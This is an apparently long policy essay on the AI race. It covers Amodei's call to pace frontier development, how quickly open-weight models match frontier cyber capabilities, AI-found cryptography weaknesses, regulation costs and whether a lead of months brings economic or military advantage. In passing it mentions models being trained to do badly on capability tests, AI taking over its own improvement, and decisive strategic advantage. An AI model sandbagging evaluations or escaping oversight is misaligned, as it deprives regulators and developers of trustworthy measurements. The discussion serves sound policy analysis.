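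In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei now calls for a US law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still opposes stopping altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a bigger sacrifice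 than the delay.

Eight days before Part 2, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a different proposal, for industry-wide limits based on perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Companies would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so nobody can compare the results (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). He also warned that capping pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity does not capture and which "may be a more dangerous path". The same objection applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, which covers only pretraining.

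### Whether an extra year or two would cost the lead

Amodei's central claim is that the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability and companies spent that time on alignment. He also claims that a coordinated slowdown would do this without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

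For the first part, he argues that extra time would have been worth little in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. The argument is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much safer an extra year would make anyone.

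We can test the second part with Aster and Birch. Let Aster represent all American companies together, and suppose it is a year away from critical capability at full speed but halves its pace to gain a year. If four-fifths of Birch's progress comes from diffusion, as in the original example, the nine-point gap shrinks to 3.6 points over the two years. To gain two years, Aster must slow to a third of its pace, and the gap shrinks to 1.6 points over three years. If diffusion supplies only 45 percent of Birch's progress, Aster is just 0.7 points ahead after two years at half pace. At a third of its pace, it loses the lead after 15 months.

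One extra year therefore looks possible if all the American companies slow down together, but it would use up most of their lead over China. Two years would probably require slowing China as well.

### China, incumbents and the law

The most common objection to pacing is that it helps China. Amodei answers in Part 2 that the United States can restrain Chinese developers by other means, chiefly export controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But his answer makes the plan depend on export controls, whose effect on the lead has been hard to detect so far. A slowdown that began before the controls tightened would be much riskier than one that began afterwards.

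Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's strategy as a whole. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a safe company's practices, partly because job candidates ask for them. Amodei concedes that this works to some extent even if the company isn't in front. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore has less reason to stay at the front, where it also pushes others to race faster.

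Critics of the employees' statement suspected that companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Some also asked why the industry needed the US government to stop work that it could stop itself. How much pacing would protect the leaders depends on the kind of limit. If every company may improve only at a fixed rate, the current ranking stays in place, which benefits Anthropic and OpenAI. A ceiling on capability would instead let Google, Meta and xAI catch up while the leaders are held below it. Amodei's assurance that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage is more consistent with a fixed rate than with a ceiling, and it will not reassure people who already suspect the companies' motives. Safety paperwork and resident evaluators would also burden small companies more than large ones, unless the rules apply only to the most capable models.

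Competition law may prevent the companies from agreeing to any of this by themselves. It generally treats a deal between rivals to limit output as an offence, and a joint slowdown could look like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that US antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause of the kind Anthropic had suggested. Fear of legal action may deter talks even if a court would rule in the companies' favour. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

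A company that publishes what it will do if its rivals are careful probably runs less legal risk than one that makes an agreement with them. A law that set the pace for every company would reduce that risk further, because the companies would only be complying with it. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic regulation of this kind instead of waiting for an international agreement. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

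## How much time governments have to respond

Governments have to prepare for dangerous AI capabilities whether or not any company slows down. The time they have to prepare depends on how quickly a capability spreads from the few developers who reach it first to everyone else.

### The adaptation buffer

A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models whose developers can monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. Other developers then match it, and eventually one of them publishes a model that anyone can download. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls the period before that release the *adaptation buffer*, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

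No government can extend the buffer forever, because reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper each year, even as reaching the frontier gets more expensive. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often run a task that needed a world-class computing cluster a couple of years earlier. Chip controls can hold back a state that wants the best model, but they do little against criminals who need only a model good enough to attack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

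Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the capability's wide release, or forecasters can see it coming sooner:

buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders can clearly foresee the capability.

If tests give three months' warning before a capability reaches the frontier, and the capability spreads six months after that, defenders have nine months to prepare.

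Governments may not use the time they have. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. She listed screening orders for synthetic DNA as one defence, but more than a year later the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, was still urging Congress to require it. IFP also argues that AI helps biological attackers more than defenders, because attackers mainly lack knowledge while defenders need factories and stockpiles.

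### From Mythos Preview to an open-weight match

The best-documented buffer so far is for cyberattacks. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to Project Glasswing, a consortium of eleven organisations, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The model could find software flaws, write working attacks on them and take over whole simulated company networks.

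OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after a rival's model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute has seen.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became freely downloadable in November. AISI reports that it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

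The time to a match depends on the skill:

| Ability | A model that matched it | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Overall jump in cyber skills | GPT-5.5 (closed), April | 0.5 |
| Finding flaws, in some scenarios | GLM-5.2 (open-weight), June | 2 to 3 |
| Attacking simulated company networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight), November | 7 to 8 |

The GLM-5.2 result comes from security researchers cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). For some flaws, there may have been no buffer. The Decoder describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased, though explaining a known flaw is easier than finding one. An attacker also has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview stood out at this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen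 benchmarks, mostly of this skill, and estimates that the model is around seven months ahead of the trend.

A jump this large could have given defenders extra time. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its earlier measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. They did, and AISI finds that their lag has stayed at about four to seven months.

The tests were small, and the networks had no active defenders. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither model succeeded on AISI's hardest network. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, so neither safeguards nor cost would stop many attackers.

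Planners can easily overestimate how much time they have left. In late summer 2026, IFP forecast that Chinese organisations would be able to use a model like Mythos widely by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, one to two months earlier than IFP had forecast.

### How fast defenders fix the flaws

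Finding software flaws early helps only if someone fixes them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

The ledger marks 4 percent of the flaws as fixed in about seven months, or 31 a month. At that rate, fixing the rest would take 13 years. The real situation is probably better, because maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed, and some reports were recent. But even at ten times that rate, clearing the backlog would take 16 months, more than twice as long as the usual buffer, and users would then have to install the fixes.

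Few defenders could make full use of the buffer. Project Glasswing covered eleven organisations. In June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. The order kept the model away from some possible attackers but also from hospitals and power companies in allied countries, which had to rely on other models.

Defenders now have less time to prepare for a slightly larger jump in capability. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the spring models beat that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Through most of 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier. With an eight-month lag and the older doubling time, frontier models could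 complete tasks twice as long as open-weight models could. With a 5.5-month lag and the newer doubling time, they can complete tasks 2.25 times as long.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the network that both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed to beat. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, counting from December 2026, one could do the same between April and July 2027, which would be the next deadline for governments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

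Some of the best proposals for defence take far longer. IFP supports a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code, and a project to have AI rewrite the most important insecure code in a safer language before 2030. Neither can be ready for the models of mid-2027, but both make sense as protection against all later models, and this is a reason to start them before anyone knows exactly what those models will do.

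### The cryptography findings

Encryption poses a different problem because the fix exists but takes years to install. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

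On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods built on different mathematics. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

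Accounts conflict on what the government asked for. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but doesn't know whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency has since disputed these accounts. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, though the companies have restricted access to their findings and won't publish their methods. On 8 December Anthropic also said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

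One reason to pause the research is that it would leave less to steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, and the joint statement cites her argument. Two of the companies found weaknesses independently, which supports it. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, they could make similar discoveries between December 2026 and May 2027 without stealing anything.

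OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but they have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Even though they knew about the problem months before the public did, they may finish only after a rival could have found the same weaknesses. Banks, hospitals and government offices got the warning in December, when three to five months had passed since the summer. That was perhaps half or more of the American lead, although VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies expected.

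A complete halt would also harm defenders, because it would stop the testing that replacement encryption methods need. Cryptographers trust a method only after many attempts to break it have failed. Keeping the work in a small, well-guarded team seems better, because it reduces the risk of theft and lets the testing continue. This could gain some months, but not the years that a move to new encryption normally takes.

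### Laws and leads

Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that AI developers can now change global security faster than states can design regulations. The dates support this claim for new laws, but less so for existing government powers.

| Government action | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
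| EU AI Act, from entry into force to those powers | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 |
| White House Accord, from signing to the deadline for standards | 29 September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 4 |
| Cryptography, from private talks to the public warning | Summer 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 3 to 5 |
| Mythos, from announcement to the order barring foreign nationals | 7 April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 to 3 |

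The EU's AI Act entered into force two years before the European Commission could enforce its rules for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That wait was about three to four times as long as the present American lead over China. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models when the Act entered into force, scored 130 on Epoch AI's index. By the time the Commission could enforce the rules, the top score was 162.5. The increase of 32.5 points is about four times the usual gap between closed and open-weight models.

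This makes the Act a poor way to respond to a particular model, but now that the two years have passed, the Commission can evaluate a new model, restrict its sale or fine its developer without waiting for another law. A law can stay useful through several generations of models if it sets out powers and procedures rather than listing particular systems or scores, which may be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

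The Accord was much faster because it is voluntary. Its six signatories have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are hiring auditors before the standards are settled. The Accord does not limit the speed of development, so Gan expects it to do little to slow the race.

Governments acted fastest when they used existing powers or private pressure. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Officials can act this way before rival developers catch up. But companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and neither Congress nor the public can tell whether officials apply it fairly. Secrecy also leaves other defenders without a warning.

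### Whether regulation would lose the race

Opponents of regulation argue that a short lead is too short to allow for it. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, and American companies are only months ahead, then rules that slow them could let China gain that advantage instead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race but disputes how much safety regulation would delay American developers. The 2025 essay examines bills that would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. It estimates that testing would cost each developer about $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion for training a future flagship model. People at AI companies told the author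 that staff, complexity and delay would raise the full cost to about 1 percent of the cost of training. Outside audits and devices that report a chip's location might add another 1 percent.

The essay estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute and that this is worth one to two years. A 2 percent rise in costs would reduce the advantage from 10 to 9.8. To turn this into lead time, suppose that a tenfold advantage is worth L months and that each equal multiple of compute is worth the same amount of time. A rise in costs by a share c then loses

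L × log₁₀(1 + c) months.

| Change | Compute advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 1% | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| Training costs rise by 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Training costs rise by 20% | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| Chip sales to China cut the advantage to twofold | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses IFP's projection, cited in the essay, of what would happen if the United States allowed sales of advanced chips. The essay's author finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support such sales.

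The cost estimate is informal, and its author favours safety rules. Even if the true cost is ten times the estimate, as in the table's 20 percent row, most of the lead remains. The actual lead is also shorter than one to two years, so each change would probably shorten it by fewer months than the table shows, though by the same share.

Delays may matter more than money. If a law makes a company wait 30 days before releasing a model, the company's public lead shrinks by a month, but its researchers can keep using the model. If the law instead requires a 30-day wait before each training run, a company that trains three models a year, one after another, could lose three months of progress annually. Limits meant to slow capability research can also use up most of a lead, as the calculations for Amodei's plan showed. It is therefore reasonable to claim that some forms of pacing would lose the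 race, but not that reporting and testing rules would.

A lead also gives little security if the model weights can be stolen. California's SB 53, one of the laws Astral Codex Ten discusses, makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights. By the same reasoning as for SL5, rules that shorten a six-month lead by six days are worth having if they reduce by just over three percentage points (6 ÷ 183) the chance of a theft that would erase the whole lead. Even perfect security at American companies would gain only limited time against open-weight models, since Moonshot can publish whatever it builds.

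Astral Codex Ten adds that modest rules now may prevent harsher ones later, because governments tend to overreact after a disaster. IFP shares this worry and gives the recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Such a ban would stop useful work as well as dangerous work, and would use up far more lead time than any testing rule.

### What governments can prepare in advance

The first section's hypothetical government needed two months to detect a capability, three to decide what to do and four to act, which was three months too slow for a six-month lead. If companies had to report within days and officials had agreed beforehand on a response, detection might take three days and the decision two weeks. The total would then be about 4.6 months, which is over a month shorter than a six-month lead but still longer than the shortest open-weight lag. Any further gain would have to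 come from acting faster, which requires trained staff and a rehearsed plan.

Detection depends on knowing about internal models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and a government that learned of it from the announcement would have lost a quarter or more of a four-to-six-month window. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Two bills in Congress would require more disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research.

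Governments can decide faster if they agree in advance on *capability triggers*, test results that set off a particular response. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for automated AI research that set such triggers, specify how much human oversight is required, and include plans for moving staff and chips to safer work. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety, defence or wider use of existing AI. The guidelines would be voluntary for now. IFP thinks most of their value would come from making officials and companies think through what they would do immediately after a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

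A trigger has to be quick to measure. "AI has doubled the speed of research" is a poor trigger because METR's estimate for Anthropic took eleven weeks and was still very uncertain. "A model takes over this simulated network without help" is much better because AISI can test it directly. Such tests become obsolete as models improve, and a developer could train its models to do badly on them, so an agency would need several tests and would have to keep some secret.

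Some responses need *standby powers*, legal authority that officials can use only under conditions set beforehand. For example, a government could be allowed to delay a model's release for 30 days after a failed test, subject to court review and an automatic end date. The June order on Mythos shows that the US government can already act fast with export controls, but lawmakers designed those to keep technology from foreigners, so they work poorly when allied defenders need access too.

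Officials also need enough expertise to use these powers well. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, with 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies. That is 0.1 to 0.3 percent of what Astral Codex Ten estimates it will cost to train one future flagship model. In a rehearsal, these staff could test how long the government takes to confirm a dangerous result, reach the companies that run power grids and get a patch installed. The first attempt would probably be slow, so it is better to rehearse before the buffer starts.

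### The danger of acting too early

A government that prepares this well may be tempted to act on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* warns that extraordinary measures are very burdensome. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas a fixed level of AI capability has no bottleneck that lasts as long.

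The more a measure costs, the surer a government should be that the threat will arrive before it acts. Suppose that being unprepared for a new cyber capability would do 20 units of damage, and that preparation would prevent all of it. A measure that costs one unit is worthwhile if the chance of the capability arriving is above 5 percent, while one that costs ten units is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50 percent. Better reporting and faster patching are low-cost measures compared with a ban on training, which is a high-cost one.

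IFP uses similar reasoning to choose its proposals. It wants measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, don't slow the use of existing AI, cost little or bring other benefits if the danger never appears, don't put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. A programme to repair open-source software passes all five tests easily. Standby powers are harder to justify on the last test, because an official could use them to favour one company or punish another. Public conditions for their use, court review and an end date would reduce that risk but slow the response a little.

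## Whether a lead of months brings economic or military advantage

The usual argument against slowing down is that the leader in AI will gain a lasting economic or military advantage. A better model doesn't bring either by itself. Someone has to turn it into a product or a weapon, and enough people have to use it before rivals have something as good. The lead that matters is therefore the *lead in use*, meaning how much sooner the leader's economy or army benefits from a new capability:

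lead in use = lead in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time.

Suppose Aster has a six-month lead in models, but its home country takes 24 months to put a new model to work and Birch's takes 18. The two countries then start using equally capable models at the same time. If Birch's country takes 30 months instead, Aster's country starts 12 months earlier.

### What a leading company can charge

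A developer profits from a lead by selling something its rivals can't yet offer. Competition limits the price to roughly

highest price = rival's price + extra value of the better model to the customer.

Suppose a customer gains $10 when Aster's model does a task and $8 when Birch's does it. If Birch charges $1, Aster can charge at most $3, and it loses the extra $2 when Birch catches up. An open-weight rival limits the leader's price further because any hosting company can run the rival's model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of the chips and electricity.

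A short lead also leaves little time to recover the cost of training. Astral Codex Ten's lower estimate of that cost for a future flagship model was $25 billion. To earn that back before a rival matches the model, a company with a six-month lead has to make more than $4 billion a month after running costs, or about half that with a 12-month lead. These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because a model keeps selling after rivals match it and the developer can reuse what it learned in the next one.

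Customers do switch to cheap substitutes. Gul reports that within a year of releasing its first MiMo models, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in the marketplace's top three by the end of the month. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its users probably switch more readily than a bank that has built one company's model into its systems. A cheap model can also account for a large share of the text but a small share of the spending.

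The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI products have few network effects, the advantages that a service such as a social network gains from having many users. Without these effects, a company that is first has little to stop its customers from leaving. Arbel and Tokson accept that companies may still stand out, for example on speed or reliability.

Cheap rivals have not stopped the leading developers from growing. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies that produce AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Customers seem willing to pay more for a model while it is better than its rivals, so a company's ability to keep charging more depends on continuing to produce better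 models.

The last step in turning a lead into economic advantage is spending the proceeds on more compute. At present, much of the money for compute comes from investors who expect future returns and from companies' other businesses. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that AI data centres, power systems and chips will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the American advantage in capital overwhelming, but notes that the productivity gains that would justify the spending have not yet appeared in the wider economy. A developer with a lead can therefore raise money for the next generation of chips long before the lead has earned enough to pay for them. Investors could quickly withdraw that funding if a nearly free rival product convinced them that a lead of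 a few months would never be profitable.

### What AI has added to the American economy

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre construction has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual boom with a scenario in which this spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

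The effect is small because of imports. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its trend, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of it went on imported equipment, which adds to production abroad. People who feel richer spend more, so the boom in AI shares had about as large an effect as the data centres.

| Case | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
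| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the rise in shares, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if the boom levels off | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if the boom keeps growing | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

These figures measure the demand the boom creates, but not any gain from using AI. The United States would have received much the same boost if its companies had built the same data centres but their models had only matched China's. The estimates therefore can't establish what a lead is worth, though they do show that an enormous investment can have a modest effect on national income.

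The benefits of a lead would have to appear in productivity, where the evidence for them is weak. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect and think the recent rise in productivity has mostly older causes.

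Furman is more hopeful about the next few years. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have learned to use it well, while others have hired people to experiment with it but have no results yet, and most have barely started. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, and rejects the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. In September he said being first will probably matter only in some areas (Sweet, 2026, *Who’ll win AI race?*).

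### How a lead could compound

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, have argued that AI could let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Their argument depends on AI raising growth far beyond what Furman expects.

Take two equal economies that both grow by 1.5 percent a year until AI raises their growth to a new, constant rate. If the leader reaches that rate earlier, it ends up larger by a factor of

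((1 + new growth rate) ÷ 1.015)^(lead in years).

| Growth with AI | Leader's advantage after a 6-month lead | Leader's advantage after a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% a year | 4% | 6% |
| 30% a year | 13% | 20% |
| 100% a year | 40% | 66% |

A six-month lead is worth half a percent of GDP at the growth rate Furman expects. Even if growth reached 30 percent a year, the leader would gain a one-off advantage that stops growing once the follower reaches the same rate.

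The gap keeps widening only if growth keeps accelerating. This could happen if AI systems made the chips, robots and discoveries that let an economy build more AI systems. Suppose the leader's output doubles in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, and so on. After t months, its output is 24/(24 − t) times its starting level. The follower follows the same path six months later.

| Months since the leader's growth took off | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
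|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |

The lead stays at six months, but the leader goes from the same size as the follower to five times as large. If the leader starts with a quarter of the world's output and every other country follows six months behind, it has half by month 21.

No real economy could follow this curve for long, because it would run short of energy, materials or places to build. If the leader stops growing at 16 times its original size, the follower reaches that size six months later and the advantage disappears. To keep an advantage, the leader would have to use those six months to gain something lasting, such as control of scarce resources.

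Some specialists take this sort of growth seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast in the five years after machines outperform people at most tasks. Output could still grow much more slowly than ideas, since companies would have to build and install whatever the machines invented.

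### Why adoption may matter more

Jeffrey Ding finds that the more than ten technologies he has studied took decades to spread through whole economies. He thinks AI, like these technologies, will need changes in how people work. In ChinAI he describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to shift their own work to designing the environment the AI agents worked in. If three engineers at an AI company had to reorganise this much, a hospital system or an army would probably need years.

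When adoption is slow, small differences in how fast countries adopt AI matter. If one country takes about ten years to put AI to full use and another is 10 percent faster, the faster country gains about a year. That is longer than the present American capability lead of six to nine months.

It is unclear whether the United States or China would adopt AI faster. According to JPMorganChase, the US government is betting on having the best models, while the Chinese government is betting on spreading cheap, good-enough ones through its factories and exporting them to developing countries. JPMorganChase thinks China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. Ding doubts that China is good at adoption. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although the country has strong cloud companies. However, cloud use is an imperfect guide to AI adoption, because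 a worker can start using a chatbot without the company moving any of its systems. Widespread adoption isn't assured in the United States either, since Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. If a drug needs three years of discovery and seven years of trials, AI that makes discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 7.3. A country that gets the same AI six months later but completes its trials in six years will have the drug after 6.8 years, half a year before the leader.

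Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent, and ask whether computer simulation or better regulation could shorten the trials. Shorter trials would also help whichever country reformed first. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the same authors, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world despite facing this kind of limit.

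The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a sufficiently capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a company's records and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. One reader of Ding's essay objected that it barely considers the possibility of very rapid improvement. Current models still require a lot of work from the people who supervise them, so the historical pattern seems the better guide for now, but it would become a poor one if models needed much less supervision.

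A lead of months can bring an economic or military advantage when no slow step stands between having the model and benefiting from it. The clearest case is research inside an AI company, which needs no outside customer or regulator. Patents are another, because the first company to file for an invention can exclude its rivals for up to 20 years, even if one of them would have made the same discovery a month later.

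### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. A country could have better weapons than any rival and win every battle it fought without coming close to such a lead.

Bostrom argues that whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days, two projects are unlikely to be in takeoff at the same time, so even a small lead could be decisive. If it takes decades, several projects will advance side by side. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. In Gan's illustrative 18-month takeoff, the leader covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. A follower making the same progress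 six months behind would be less than halfway up the scale when the leader finished.

Having the better model is only the start of the military chain too. The uses differ mainly in what else they need.

| Use | What it needs besides the model | Whether a lead of months could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer networks | A way to reach the target, and flaws that nobody has fixed | Yes, while the target stays vulnerable |
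| Analysing intelligence and planning operations | Secure computers, good data and officers who trust the results | Possibly, if the forces already use similar tools |
| Better control of existing drones | A tested software update | Possibly |
| New kinds of drones and missiles | Factories, components and trained crews | Rarely |
| Finding submarines or stopping a missile attack | Large numbers of new sensors or interceptors | Very unlikely, unless AI also speeds up construction |

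### Cyber operations

The best evidence that a lead of months can matter comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that defenders recommend.

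| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

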